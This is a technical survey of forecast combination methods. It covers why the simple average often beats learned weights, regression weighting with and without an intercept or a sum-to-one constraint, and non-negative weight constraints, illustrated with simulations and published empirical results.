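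They also support the common advice to ignore the covariances when estimating weights. In the running example, inverse-variance weighting would put 0.6 on the first forecast if the error variances were known, instead of the optimal 0.78. But with normal errors, its estimated weight varies only about a third as much from sample to sample as the full formula's. With 20 periods of data, the expected MSFE is about 0.99 for inverse-variance weights, 1.01 for the full formula and 1.025 for the simple average. The full formula does better than inverse-variance weights only after about 30 periods.

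Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, give a more formal account. The usual derivation of optimal weights treats them as fixed numbers, but estimated weights are random. A combination of two unbiased forecasts is biased if the weight on the first tends to be high when that forecast is above the second. The bias equals the covariance between that weight and the gap between the forecasts. Random weights generally also increase the variance, so a combination with estimated optimal weights can do worse than the simple average, or even worse than one of the original forecasts.

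In their simulations, they generate a series in which each value depends on the previous two, and combine a forecast based on the last value with one based on the value before it. They estimate the weights from 30 observations and repeat this a million times. The squared bias is negligible in every design, so nearly all the added error comes from variance. When equal weights are optimal, estimating the full formula usually raises the error variance by 3–4%, close to the 1/30 (3.3%) that the simple rule gives.

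Learning the weights helps when the two forecasts differ more. In the most unequal design, the error variance is 2.71 for the simple average and 2.28 for learned weights, about 16% lower. In a less unequal design, the two tie at 1.46. The simple average's loss against the true optimal weights in that design is 3.7%, almost exactly the loss at which the break-even rule predicts a tie.

This result is compatible with later work by Zischke and colleagues, although the two seem to conflict. According to Wang and colleagues, Zischke and colleagues found that in large samples, estimating the weights adds no bias or variability to a combination's measured performance. An error in the weights raises the MSFE in proportion to the error's square, so the increase shrinks in proportion to 1/T, while most sampling errors shrink in proportion to 1/√T. In a very large sample, the increase is therefore tiny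 compared with the other sources of variation, but it can still cancel the gain from optimal weights if that gain is only a few per cent.

### How large the gains can be

Estimation error explains the puzzle only if the gains from optimal weights are small. Elliott and Liao look for evidence in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2019. They take all 6,648 groups of three people who forecast real GDP in more than 40 of the same periods. The simple average beats learned weights in about half of the groups on data not used for fitting, even though combining three forecasts requires only two free weights. Many of the groups share members, so this is far fewer than 6,648 independent tests.

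The forecasters also resemble each other. Elliott and Liao remove the common surprise by measuring each forecast against an estimate of the best possible forecast. The remaining errors have similar variances for most pairs of forecasters and are positively correlated for every pair. However, that estimate comes from an autoregression with one lag, and any mistake in it affects all the remaining errors at once, which makes the forecasters look more alike.

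They next draw random correlation matrices with equal variances, no negative correlations and no negative optimal weights. In the vast majority of draws, the simple average does less than 5% worse than the optimal weights. With seven forecasts and 100 periods, the loss from having to learn the weights is about 6%, which exceeds the gain from optimal weighting in nearly all the draws. Even with 200 periods, the loss from learning exceeds that gain in 90% of the draws.

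Under the same restrictions, the simple average does worst when one group of forecasts has uncorrelated errors and the others are nearly copies of one another, because it counts almost the same forecast many times. The best weights are then zero on the near-copies and equal on the rest, so the largest gains over the simple average come from dropping some forecasts and averaging the others.

This suggests averaging different subsets of the forecasts and keeping the average with the lowest past MSFE. The table gives Elliott and Liao's simulated MSFEs for seven forecasts with a record of 100 periods.

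| Design | True optimal weights | Simple average | Learned weights | Best past subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two distinct forecasts, five near-copies | 1.500 | 1.715 | 1.596 | 1.528 |
| Six distinct forecasts, one to drop | 1.167 | 1.183 | 1.242 | 1.232 |
| Random correlations, no negative optimal weights | 1.404 | 1.427 | 1.495 | 1.464 |
| Random correlations, negative optimal weights allowed | 1.313 | 1.469 | 1.398 | 1.465 |

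The last two rows show how much the result depends on ruling out negative optimal weights. Without that restriction, learned weights beat the simple average by about 5%. The survey supports similar variances and positive correlations, but neither rules out negative optimal weights when there are more than two forecasts. The case for small gains is therefore weaker than the random draws suggest.

Elliott and Liao also show that with very many forecasts, the simple average and the optimal weights can reach the same MSFE, even before estimation error is taken into account, if no common pattern dominates the forecasters' errors once the unavoidable surprise has been removed. Their survey evidence counts against this condition, since a positive correlation between every pair implies a common error that averaging can't remove. If the correlations are all about equal, the simple average is still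 optimal, but for the reason given earlier.

### Relationships that change

Estimation error shrinks as the record grows. But if relationships change, a longer record may not help, because the older rows reflect relationships that no longer hold.

Suppose the two forecasters in the running example swap places, so that the first now has an error variance of 1.5 and the second 1. Someone who had learned the old optimal weights exactly would still put 0.78 on the first forecast, for an MSFE of 1.233, while the simple average stays at 1.025. The learned weights beat the average by 0.069 before the swap and trail it by 0.208 afterward, three times as much. To match the average over time, they would need the original ordering to hold in three periods out of four.

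*Pooling of Forecasts* (2002) also points out that after a sudden shift in the average level of a series, the best model may be one that added nothing to the others before the shift. Averaging the forecasts of all the models can therefore be sensible, even if some of them looked useless in the past.

Using only recent data helps the weights adapt to changing relationships, but cutting the record from 80 quarters to 40 doubles the (N − 1)/T term, from 11% to 23% with ten forecasts. The relationships therefore have to change a lot to justify the shorter record.

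*Improving the Simple Average Combined Forecast via Factor-Adjusted Regularization* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a working paper from the University of California, Riverside, shows that estimation error may not be the only reason the simple average is hard to beat. Lee and Lee make 119 forecasts for each of five monthly US series, each from a single predictor. They learn the weights from 480 months of data and test them over 120 months ending in December 2019. Ordinary least squares on all 119 forecasts has an MSFE 14% to 106% higher than the simple average's.

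If relationships are stable and errors are normal, estimating 119 coefficients from 480 months should add about 33% to the optimal MSFE. The optimal MSFE can't exceed the simple average's, so the least squares MSFE should be at most about 33% higher than the average's. It exceeds that limit in 13 of the 15 combinations of series and horizon. One possible reason is that relationships changed, since the first test forecasts use weights learned largely from the 1970s to the 2000s. Occasional extreme months could also have distorted the weights. The 15 results all come from the same decade, so they aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

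Lee and Lee's main contribution is a method that starts with the simple average and adds only selected deviations of individual forecasts from it, using penalties to limit the estimation error. One version, which adds the deviations in small steps, reduces the MSFE by 12–13% for two inflation measures and unemployment one month ahead. Three months ahead, its results range from 5% better than the simple average to 1% worse. These results suggest that the individual forecasts contain useful information beyond their average, at least at short horizons, and that unrestricted least squares extracts it poorly.

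### Selected forecasts and weak tests

Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015) point out in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* that researchers usually screen out poor models before combining the rest, and that professional forecasters do the same before they answer a survey. The forecasts that remain are similar in quality, which favours equal weights. Researchers may also be less likely to draw attention to the simple average when it does badly.

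They therefore dispute the common description of the simple average as robust. Adding a poor or redundant forecast can change its performance considerably. In one example with two models, the first uses the only predictor that matters, and the second always forecasts the historical mean. In a long sample, no combination of the two can beat the first model, and if the predictor accounts for half of the target's variance, the simple average's MSFE is 25% higher than the first model's.

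Here the sensible goal is to match the best candidate, which Qian and colleagues call *combining for adaptation*. *Combining for improvement* means trying to beat all the candidates, which is possible when they use different information or have different flaws. In theory, the unavoidable error added by trying to match the best forecast grows only with the logarithm of N, while in long records the error added by estimating the best weights grows almost in proportion to N. A forecaster who always estimates optimal weights takes on the larger error even when those weights offer no gain. Qian and colleagues suggest including the simple average as a candidate alongside more ambitious combinations, so that the second stage can fall back on it.

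In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) attribute the puzzle to weak tests as well as to the learned weights. In one of their simulations, the optimal weight on the first model is 0.25, far from the 0.5 in the simple average. With fewer than 1,000 observations, half for fitting and half for testing, the test detects the advantage of learned weights less than half the time. A study that finds no significant difference between learned weights and the simple average may therefore have missed a real one. But weak tests can't explain why the simple average so often has the lower MSFE.

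Their remedy is to estimate the models and the weights together, choosing all the parameters to make the combined forecast as accurate as possible. The usual procedure fits each model separately and then learns the weights, so no model's parameters are chosen to complement the other models. Joint estimation resolves the puzzle in their example with daily US share returns. It isn't possible with survey forecasts, because the models behind them are usually unknown. With many models and a short record, it also requires estimating even more parameters at once.

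### When the average should lose

Learned weights are most likely to beat the simple average when there are few forecasts and a long, stable record. With two forecasts and 80 quarters of data, estimating the weights raises the MSFE only a little over 1% above its optimal value, so even a small gain over equal weights can outweigh the estimation error. With 20 forecasts and the same data length, the increase is more than 30%.

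A long record can come from many series instead of many years of one. In the M4 competition, according to Wang and colleagues, the second most accurate method learned from many thousands of series at once how to weight nine standard models. It used 42 features of each series, so the weights could vary with the kind of data. This works when the series are similar enough that some help to forecast others. Such series are harder to find for a central bank that wants to forecast its own country's growth.

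Learned weights are also more likely to beat the simple average when the forecasts differ greatly in accuracy. If the second forecaster's error variance in the running example were 4 instead of 1.5, the simple average would have an MSFE of 1.65, against 0.99 for the optimal weights. A handful of periods would be enough to learn useful weights. Using the first forecast alone would give an MSFE of 1.00, so dropping the worse forecaster would achieve nearly all of the gain.

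Changing the weights can't remove a bias that all the forecasts share if the weights must add up to one. If every forecaster is half a point too low on average, so is every such combination, and this adds 0.25 to the MSFE. Adding a constant to the combination removes the bias. With 80 quarters of data and an error variance of about 1, estimating that constant adds only about 0.013 to the MSFE.

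## Regression weights: the intercept and the sum of the weights

Two ways to loosen Bates and Granger's formula are to add a constant and to let the weights sum to something other than one. Granger and Ramanathan (1984), in *Improved methods of combining forecasts*, treated both as choices in a regression of past outcomes on the candidate forecasts, and compared three methods.

| Method | Regression | Restriction on the weights | Coefficients to estimate |
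|---|---|---|---|
| A | y = w₁f₁ + … + w_N f_N + error | none | N |
| B | y = w₁f₁ + … + w_N f_N + error | add up to one | N − 1 |
| C | y = w₀ + w₁f₁ + … + w_N f_N + error | none | N + 1 |

They recommended C. Others had combined forecasts by regression before them, and Clemen's 1989 review mentions a 1967 proposal by Crane and Crotty.

Put the T past outcomes in a column y and the forecasts in a T × N table F. Least squares then gives the weights for A:

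w_A = (F′F)⁻¹F′y

C uses the same formula after adding a column of ones to F. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025), in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*, express B's weights as a correction to A's. If S is the sum of A's weights,

w_B = w_A − (S − 1) × (F′F)⁻¹ι / (ι′(F′F)⁻¹ι)

The earlier regression of e₂ on e₂ − e₁ is the two-forecast version of B. With N forecasts, we subtract the last one from the outcome and from each of the others, then run the regression without an intercept. The last forecast's weight is one minus the sum of the other weights.

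B gives exactly the Bates-Granger weights. When the weights add up to one, the combination's error is the weighted sum of the individual errors:

y − (w₁f₁ + … + w_N f_N) = w₁e₁ + … + w_N e_N

Minimising the average square of the left-hand side therefore means minimising w′Σw, where Σ contains the average squared errors and the average products of errors in the record. The optimal-weight formula solves the same problem. The averages in Σ include each forecast's bias, so B counts bias as part of a forecast's inaccuracy, whereas C removes the average bias before measuring how useful the forecast is.

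### Fit to past data

On the rows used for fitting, B always has the largest squared error, A the next largest and C the smallest, apart from ties. Least squares picks the best coefficients from those it may choose. A can choose any weights that B can, and C can copy A by setting its intercept to zero. Zou and colleagues' formulas also give the size of the first gap. B's sum of squared errors exceeds A's by

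(S − 1)² / (ι′(F′F)⁻¹ι)

This ordering follows from arithmetic and need not hold for new data. *Exercise 11* (Fomby 2016), a set of course answers, gives a small example using quarterly US hog prices from Brandt and Bessler. It combines two forecasts, one from an econometric model and one from an ARIMA model that uses only past prices. Fomby fits B and C to the 16 quarters of 1976–79 and tests them on the next eight. The table adds results for A on the same data.

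| Method | Intercept | Weight, econometric | Weight, ARIMA | Mean squared error, 1976–79 | Mean squared error, 1980–81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | – | 0.50 | 0.50 | 11.91 | 31.02 |
| B | – | 0.16 | 0.84 | 10.72 | 29.81 |
| A | – | 0.30 | 0.68 | 10.00 | 30.73 |
| C | 2.89 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 9.93 | 29.16 |

A fits the past better than B but forecasts worse. The econometric forecasts were 2.09 too high on average in the fitting period, compared with 0.43 for the ARIMA forecasts. C corrects this bias, which is one reason it gives the econometric model more weight than B does.

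Eight quarters are too few to support Fomby's conclusion that C won because an intercept was useful. In the third quarter of 1980, every combination was more than 10 too low, and this one quarter accounts for over half of each regression's squared error. Without it, the mean squared errors would be 15.4 for A and B and 15.5 for C.

### What the intercept does

Least squares sets the intercept so that the errors in the fitting period average zero. C's forecast is therefore

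past average of y + w₁(f₁ − its past average) + … + w_N(f_N − its past average)

The combination starts from the target's historical mean and moves away from it when the forecasts differ from their own past averages. A constant bias in a forecast cancels out because it is also in that forecast's past average. If the weights add up to less than one, the combination moves less far from the mean than the forecasts do.

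This pull towards the mean helps when forecasts are noisy. Suppose the target has a variance of 4, and each of two forecasts equals the outcome plus independent noise with a variance of 1. Both are unbiased. Averaging them halves the noise, so the simple average has an MSFE of 0.50. But the average has a variance of 4.5, so it moves around more than the target does. The best multiplier is 4/4.5, or 0.89, which means a weight of 0.44 on each forecast. The MSFE is then

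4 − 4²/4.5 = 0.44

The weights sum to 0.89, and the intercept is the remaining 0.11 times the historical mean. If that mean is 2 and the two forecasts average 5, the combined forecast is 0.22 + 0.89 × 5, or 4.67.

A can't do this properly because it has no intercept, so reducing the weights pulls the forecast towards zero. With a mean of 2, A's lowest possible MSFE is 0.47, and with a mean of 10 it gains almost nothing over the simple average. This is consistent with *Nonnegativity Restricted Least Squares combinations* (1992), which shows that the benefit of restricting the weights depends on the length of the record and the mean level of the data.

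The weights in C can also add up to more than one. In the earlier example, two analysts with separate pieces of news both forecast 3 when the best forecast was 4. If the forecast based on public information is always 2, C can produce the best forecast with weights of 1 and 1 and an intercept of −2. Forecasters who each know something different tend to be too cautious as a group, and weights that add up to more than one correct for that.

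In the noisy example, the simple average's MSFE is 12.5% above the minimum. With three coefficients to estimate, C needs about 24 periods to match the simple average.

#### When the bias changes

Now suppose both forecasts were one point too low throughout the fitting period. C learns to add 0.89 to offset this, so its MSFE stays at 0.44, while the simple average's rises to 1.50. If the forecasters then correct their error, C still adds 0.89, so its MSFE rises to 1.23, while the simple average's falls to 0.50. If they overcorrect and become one point too high, C's MSFE is 3.60 and the simple average's is 1.50.

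The pull towards the historical mean can go wrong in the same way. If the target's mean rises from 2 to 6 and the unbiased forecasts follow it, C's forecasts are 0.44 too low on average. Its MSFE is 0.64, compared with 0.50 for the simple average.

Biases can change because the forecasters change. Colino, Irwin and colleagues (2012), in *Composite and Outlook Forecast Accuracy*, studied hog-price forecasts from four US public programmes, only one of which had the same expert throughout.

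Many professional forecasts also have little bias to correct. Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, examined forecasts of US gross national product (GNP) from four econometric models. None of the 32 average errors differed significantly from zero at the 5% level. Subtracting the average errors made the combined forecasts slightly worse.

### Free weights and persistent errors

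Diebold pointed out in 1988 that free weights can give the combination serially correlated errors, meaning that one period's error helps to predict the next. This can happen even when the individual forecasts have no such problem. For method A, Zou and colleagues' derivation amounts to

combined forecast − y = y × (sum of weights − 1) − (w₁e₁ + … + w_N e_N)

If the weights add up to one, the first term vanishes and only a weighted sum of the original errors remains. Otherwise, part of the target itself enters the error. Because most economic series are persistent, this part of the error is persistent too.

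With C, the intercept offsets the first term only when the target is at its historical mean. In the noisy example, suppose the target has a correlation of 0.9 with its previous value and the noise is uncorrelated over time. Successive errors then have a correlation of 0.10 with the optimal weight sum of 0.89, and 0.54 with a sum of 0.7. A little serial correlation can therefore be acceptable if it comes with less noise, but a lot of it suggests that the weights are too small.

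The problem is worse for a series that grows. Suppose the weights add up to 0.98 and an intercept of 2 makes the combination right on average when the target is near 100. By the time the target reaches 200, the combined forecast is 2 too low on average, and the gap keeps widening. Forecasting growth rates usually avoids this. Another option is to subtract the latest known outcome from both the target and every forecast before fitting the weights.

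Serial correlation in the errors can also be useful, since a forecaster can predict part of the next error and correct for it. Wang and colleagues report that Diebold improved combined forecasts by modelling this correlation, and that Coulson and Robins did so in 1993 by adding the target's previous value to the regression.

### When the forecasts are nearly the same

Near-duplicate forecasts are an extreme case of *collinearity*. Forecasts of the same target usually move together, which makes their contributions hard to separate in a regression. Suppose C combines two forecasts that each have a variance of 4, the regression error has a variance of 1, and there are 40 rows of data. The standard error of each weight is about 0.09 if the forecasts have a correlation of 0.5, and about 0.40 if the correlation is 0.98.

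The sum of the weights is much easier to estimate, with a standard error of only about 0.08 even at a correlation of 0.98. The record shows how the outcome moves when both forecasts rise together, but contains few cases in which one rises without the other. So when one weight is estimated too high, the other is estimated too low. This is how the near-duplicates in the earlier example got weights of 1.5 and −0.5.

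Requiring the weights to add up to one doesn't solve the problem, because the data already determine their sum well. Clemen and Winkler's GNP forecasts show how badly B can do. The errors of their four models had correlations between 0.82 and 0.96. In one extreme case, with weights learned from only five quarters, the forecasts and weights were as follows.

| | Wharton | Chase | DRI | BEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
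| Forecast of growth, % | 8.5 | 7.4 | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| Weight | −2.36 | 0.12 | 3.36 | −0.11 |

The combined forecast was for a deep recession, with growth of −9.0%, but actual growth was 6.8%. The simple average would have been 6.7%. DRI's forecast differed from the other three by about five points that quarter, and the weights greatly magnified the gap.

### Comparisons of the three methods

In their main test, Clemen and Winkler used data from 1971 to 1982 and learned each set of weights from the previous 20 quarters. They tested forecasts one to four quarters ahead. The table gives the mean squared errors on quarters not used for fitting.

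| Target and horizon | Simple average | B | A | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal GNP, 1 quarter | 18.2 | 25.3 | 27.0 | 30.7 |
| Nominal GNP, 2 quarters | 31.9 | 34.6 | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| Nominal GNP, 3 quarters | 43.8 | 42.2 | 41.9 | 42.6 |
| Nominal GNP, 4 quarters | 47.9 | 76.5 | 55.5 | 45.0 |
| Real GNP, 1 quarter | 11.3 | 13.7 | 15.0 | 18.7 |
| Real GNP, 2 quarters | 17.8 | 19.6 | 18.3 | 21.4 |
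| Real GNP, 3 quarters | 21.9 | 27.1 | 25.1 | 26.5 |
| Real GNP, 4 quarters | 22.3 | 31.0 | 27.9 | 28.6 |

The regressions beat the simple average in only four of 24 comparisons. On average, their errors were higher by 25% for B, 19% for A and 29% for C. With four forecasts and 20 quarters, estimation error alone should add about 15%, 20% and 25% respectively, so it could account for most of these increases. Clemen and Winkler presented the results as evidence against Granger and Ramanathan's advice that the weighted average should "be abandoned in favour of an unrestricted linear combination including a constant term".

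Two other studies from 1986 also favoured restrictions. Clemen (1986), in *Linear constraints and the efficiency of combined forecasts*, argued that restricting the weights can improve forecasts by reducing estimation error, and found small gains for GNP forecasts from four econometric models. Holden and Peel (1986), in *An empirical investigation of combinations of economic forecasts*, studied forecasts of British growth and inflation. For the econometric forecasts, a restricted combination did better than both an unrestricted one and the simple average.

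Colino and colleagues ran a longer test. They combined each programme's forecasts with forecasts from futures prices and two time-series models. They learned the weights from 1985 onwards and tested the combinations from 1994 to 2010, or to 2007 for the Illinois/Purdue programme. They also tried a simpler regression, with an intercept and the simple average as its only predictor. The table averages the results for the Iowa, Missouri and Illinois/Purdue programmes. Each figure is the MSFE divided by the simple average's MSFE.

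| Horizon | B | A | C | Intercept and slope on the simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 2 quarters | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| 3 quarters | 1.12 | 1.14 | 1.17 | 1.06 |

One quarter ahead, all three regressions clearly beat the simple average, and for Iowa the differences were statistically significant. The regressions did better because one forecast was much more accurate than the rest. In the Iowa comparison, futures prices had a root mean squared error of 3.72, while the other three forecasts had errors of 4.87 or more. B's error was 3.65, so most of its advantage came from relying on futures prices. Three quarters ahead, no forecast stood out and the simple average did best.

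The intercept rarely helped. Method A, which has no intercept, had a smaller error than method C, which has one, in eight of the nine combinations of programme and horizon. These nine results are not independent, because the programmes share futures prices and similar models, but they agree with the GNP evidence. Some practical guides now leave the intercept out. The World Bank's *Forecast Combination*, for example, uses Granger and Ramanathan's methods except the one with an intercept.

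The evidence for choosing between A and B is much weaker. A did better than B in five of the eight GNP comparisons, and their hog-price results are close at every horizon. The sum-to-one constraint leaves only one fewer coefficient to estimate, so large differences would be surprising unless the forecasts are biased or the weights are very unstable.

### Choosing among A, B and C

Before using any of these methods, a forecaster should refit the weights at each past date and plot them. Adding one row to a record of 40 should rarely move a weight by more than a fraction of its standard error. Larger jumps usually mean that the forecasts are too similar or that a few unusual periods dominate the record. The forecaster should also check any combined forecast that falls outside the range of the candidates. Clemen and Winkler reduced B's mean squared error by 7% on average by moving such forecasts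 back to the edge of that range. Switching to the simple average reduced it by 18%.

A weight sum far from one needs an explanation, such as noisy forecasts or forecasters with different information. Otherwise, it may reflect a trend in the target or a break in the record. The forecaster should also plot the combination's errors over time and against the level of the target. If the errors drift in one direction, the intercept is probably out of date or the weights don't suit a growing series.

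A formal test can help to decide whether C's extra flexibility is worthwhile. Trenkler and Liski (1986), in a note that extends Clemen's article and shares its title, propose an F-test of the restrictions. B imposes two restrictions on C, a zero intercept and weights that add up to one, so the statistic is

F = [(SSR_B − SSR_C)/2] / [SSR_C/(T − N − 1)]

where SSR is the sum of squared errors in the fitting period. For the hog prices of 1976–79, the sums are 171.5 and 158.9, which gives F = 0.51. The 5% critical value is 3.81, so the data provide no reason to reject B. For forecast accuracy, a rough guide is that C's two extra coefficients pay for themselves when F is above about 2.

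If the record is long enough to justify trying learned weights, B is the sensible default. A is suitable when the forecasts are wrong by a fairly constant percentage, or when the target averages close to zero. C is worth using if F is above 2, the target has no trend, and the bias has the same sign and a similar size in both halves of the record. If the bias is stable but C's weights add up to roughly one, adding an intercept to B is better and requires only one more coefficient. If the weights are unstable under every method, the forecaster can merge the near-identical forecasts or return to the simple average, with an intercept and slope if the record supports them.

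## Non-negative weights and what each constraint costs

Clemen and Winkler's forecast of a deep recession came from a weight of −2.36 on one model and 3.36 on another. A rule against negative weights would have prevented it. If the weights must also add up to one, the combined forecast can't fall outside the range of the individual forecasts. But negative weights are sometimes right, and then the rule makes the forecast worse.

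When the error covariance c in the running example is 1.1, the optimal weights are 1.33 and −0.33, with an MSFE of 0.967. If weights can't be negative, the best choice is to use the first forecast alone, which has an MSFE of 1.00, 3.4% above the optimum. The simple average has an MSFE of 1.175, 22% above the optimum.

### When optimal weights turn negative

With two forecasts, the less accurate one gets a negative weight when the correlation of the errors exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger one. That threshold is 0.82 in the running example, so a covariance of 1.1, which is a correlation of 0.90, makes the weight negative. If the second forecast had an error variance of 4, any correlation above 0.5 would make its weight negative.

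Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, explain why giving a forecast a negative weight can help. When two forecasts have highly correlated errors, the errors usually have the same sign, so the outcome tends to lie outside the range of the two forecasts, on the side of the better one. Averkamp (2024), in *Forecast Combination with Constrained Weights*, retells an example from Bates and Granger in which the forecasts are 80 and 100 and the outcome is 120. If the weights must sum to one, the combination equals 120 only with a weight of −1 on the first forecast and 2 on the second.

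The optimal combination in the running example can be written as

1.33f₁ − 0.33f₂ = f₁ + 0.33(f₁ − f₂)

When the first forecast is one point above the second, it is too low by a third of a point on average. If the forecasts are 2.0 and 1.4, the combination is therefore 2.2.

With more than two forecasts, we can regress one forecast's errors on the errors of all the others. That forecast's optimal weight is negative if the coefficients add up to more than one, which restates a condition in Radchenko and colleagues. A forecast can meet this condition without being very similar to any one of the others.

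One simulation uses a series that tends to reverse direction, with a correlation of −0.5 between successive values. The first forecast is the latest value, and the second is a quarter of the value before that. The first forecast is usually wrong about the direction, so its optimal weight is −0.29. The optimal combination has an MSFE of 1.107. If negative weights are forbidden, the best option is the second forecast alone, which has an MSFE of 1.25, or 13% higher.

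Negative weights can be optimal even for uncorrelated errors if past data predict that both forecasts will miss in the same direction. Suppose the first forecast is expected to be 2 points too low and the second 0.5 too low, and the remaining errors are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 0.5. The best weight on the first forecast is −0.08, and the MSFE is 0.73. Correcting each forecast for its predicted error and then averaging them reduces the MSFE to 0.25. A negative weight can be a sign of a bias that the forecaster should correct directly.

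### Why negative weights are fragile

The forecaster has to estimate c, and the weights are most sensitive to the estimate when the errors are highly correlated. If c is zero, an estimation error of 0.05 moves the first weight by only 0.004. If c is 1.1, an estimate of 1.05 gives weights of 1.13 and −0.13, while an estimate of 1.15 gives 1.75 and −0.75. The second pair has a true MSFE of 1.019, worse than that of the first forecast alone.

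This calculation overstates how fragile learned weights are, because the errors in estimating the variances and the covariance partly offset one another. The next table accounts for this offset and gives the approximate expected MSFE for weights that add up to one, assuming stable relationships and normally distributed errors.

| Periods in the record | c = 0.8, negative weights allowed | c = 0.8, not allowed | c = 1.1, negative weights allowed | c = 1.1, not allowed |
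|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.009 | 0.994 | 1.020 | 1.017 |
| 40 | 0.981 | 0.977 | 0.992 | 1.005 |
| 80 | 0.968 | 0.967 | 0.979 | 1.001 |

When c is 0.8, both optimal weights are positive, and the constraint helps by removing bad estimates. With 20 periods, the estimated weight on the second forecast is negative in about 18% of records, and setting it to zero is then always an improvement. When c is 1.1, the constraint still helps very slightly with 20 periods, even though it rules out the true optimal weights. With 80 periods, it makes the combined forecast about 2% worse.

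Radchenko and colleagues describe replacing negative weight estimates with zero as a trade-off between bias and variance. It pushes the average weight up, away from its optimal value, but makes the weight vary less from one record to the next.

### Solving the constrained regression

A regression with non-negative weights minimises the usual sum of squared errors,

Σ (y − w₁f₁ − … − w_N f_N)², with every wᵢ ≥ 0

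The solution has no general formula because we don't know in advance which weights will be zero. If we did, we could delete those forecasts and run an ordinary regression on the rest. A common algorithm therefore searches for which forecasts to keep.

1. Start with no forecasts. If the weights must add up to one, start with the most accurate forecast instead.
2. Among the excluded forecasts, find the one for which a small positive weight would reduce the squared error fastest, and add it.
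3. Refit the weights of the included forecasts by least squares, keeping the sum-to-one constraint if there is one.
4. If any weight comes out negative, move from the old weights towards the new ones only until the first weight reaches zero. Drop that forecast and refit.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no excluded forecast would reduce the squared error.

An intercept can be added, and its sign is left free.

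Without the sum-to-one constraint, step 2 multiplies each excluded forecast by the combination's current error in every past period and adds up the products. If the total is positive, a small weight on that forecast would help. With the constraint, an excluded forecast would help if its error has a lower covariance with the combination's error than the included forecasts' errors do.

For example, suppose three forecasts have error variances of 1, 1.2 and 2. The error covariance is 0.6 between the first and second, 1.1 between the first and third, and 0.9 between the second and third. With negative weights allowed, the optimal weights are 0.79, 0.45 and −0.24, and the MSFE is 0.797.

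The search for non-negative weights that add up to one starts with the first forecast, whose error has a variance of 1. Its covariance with the second forecast's error is only 0.6, so the second forecast enters the combination. Refitting gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and an MSFE of 0.84. The third forecast's error has a covariance of 0.6 × 1.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 1.02 with the combination's error, which exceeds 0.84, so the third forecast gets zero weight and the search ends.

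A shortcut is to set the negative weight to zero and rescale the other two, which gives weights of 0.64 and 0.36. The MSFE is then 0.841, which is hardly worse. The shortcut is riskier with many forecasts, because dropping one forecast can change the sign of another's weight.

#### Why many weights are exactly zero

An unrestricted weight equals zero only by coincidence. With two forecasts and both constraints, every record that would have produced a negative weight produces a zero weight instead. In the running example with c = 1.1, this happens in about 95% of records with 80 periods. With many forecasts, the constraints often set several weights to zero at once, and can set most of them to zero.

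A useful forecast can get a weight of zero. In the 18% of 20-period records mentioned above, the second forecast gets a zero although its optimal weight is 0.22. When two forecasts are similar, the zero can also switch back and forth between them as new rows are added.

### The constraint as a correction to the covariances

In 2003, Jagannathan and Ma studied the same constraint in share portfolios, where it means that an investor can't sell borrowed shares. Zou and colleagues apply their result to forecasts. Weights that are non-negative and add up to one are also the unrestricted optimal weights for a different covariance matrix,

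Σ̃ = Σ − (δι′ + ιδ′)

where δ has one entry per forecast. The entry is zero for every forecast with a positive weight. For an excluded forecast, it is the amount by which its covariance with the combination's error exceeds the combination's MSFE.

In the three-forecast example, that amount is 1.02 − 0.84 = 0.18 for the third forecast. We subtract 0.18 from each of its covariances and twice as much from its variance. The covariances fall from 1.1 and 0.9 to 0.92 and 0.72, and the variance falls from 2 to 1.64. The ordinary formula, which allows negative weights, then gives weights of exactly 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

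This helps if the estimated covariances were too high. The largest entries in an estimated matrix are the most likely to be overestimates, and they are also the ones that produce negative weights. Reducing them can improve the forecast even when the true optimal weights are negative, as in the 20-period row of the table above.

The correction leaves the variances and covariances among the included forecasts unchanged, so their weights can still be unstable. The data also determine the size of the correction, whereas the penalties in the next section let the forecaster choose how strongly to pull the weights.

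### Five sets of allowed weights

Zou and colleagues compare five sets of allowed weights, which they label A to E. Since their set C differs from Granger and Ramanathan's method C, the table uses names instead of letters. In the last column, Q is the sum of squares of the N current forecasts.

| Set | Requirement | Includes the simple average | Many exact zeros | Upper bound on variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
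| Free (A) | none | yes | no | none |
| Sum-to-one (B) | weights add up to one | yes | no | none |
| Zero-to-one (C) | each weight is between 0 and 1 | yes | possible | N × Q |
| Convex (D) | both of the above | yes | possible | Q |
| Unit-norm (E) | squared weights add up to one | no | no | Q |

The zero-to-one set is slightly stricter than non-negativity because it also caps each weight at one. The weights can still sum to anything from 0 to N.

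The unit-norm constraint comes from a 2014 article by Hsiao and Wan. Their method finds the weights that minimise the average square of the weighted sum of forecast errors, subject to the squared weights adding up to one. As Zou and colleagues present it, the solution is the eigenvector of the matrix of average error products that has the smallest eigenvalue. Hsiao and Wan argue that this makes the weights less sensitive to extreme outcomes and less likely to become very large.

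In the running example with c = 0.8, the unit-norm weights are 0.81 and −0.59, which sum to only 0.21. If both forecasts are 3, the combined forecast is 0.64. Rescaling the weights to sum to one gives 3.78 and −2.78, with an MSFE of about 9. The method in this form is therefore a poor choice for ordinary forecasts of the same target.

#### Bias

As with methods A, B and C, adding a constraint cannot improve the fit to past data. For new data, Zou and colleagues hold the forecasts fixed and assume that the expected outcome is a constant plus a weighted sum of the forecasts. Their Proposition 1 is about the bias of the combined forecast.

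If the constant isn't zero, only the regression with an intercept is unbiased. If it is zero, free weights are unbiased with or without an intercept. By the proposition, the convex set's bias is then at least as high as that of the sum-to-one and zero-to-one sets. The proposition includes no ranking between those two. All four constrained sets, including the unit-norm set, have at least as much bias as free weights.

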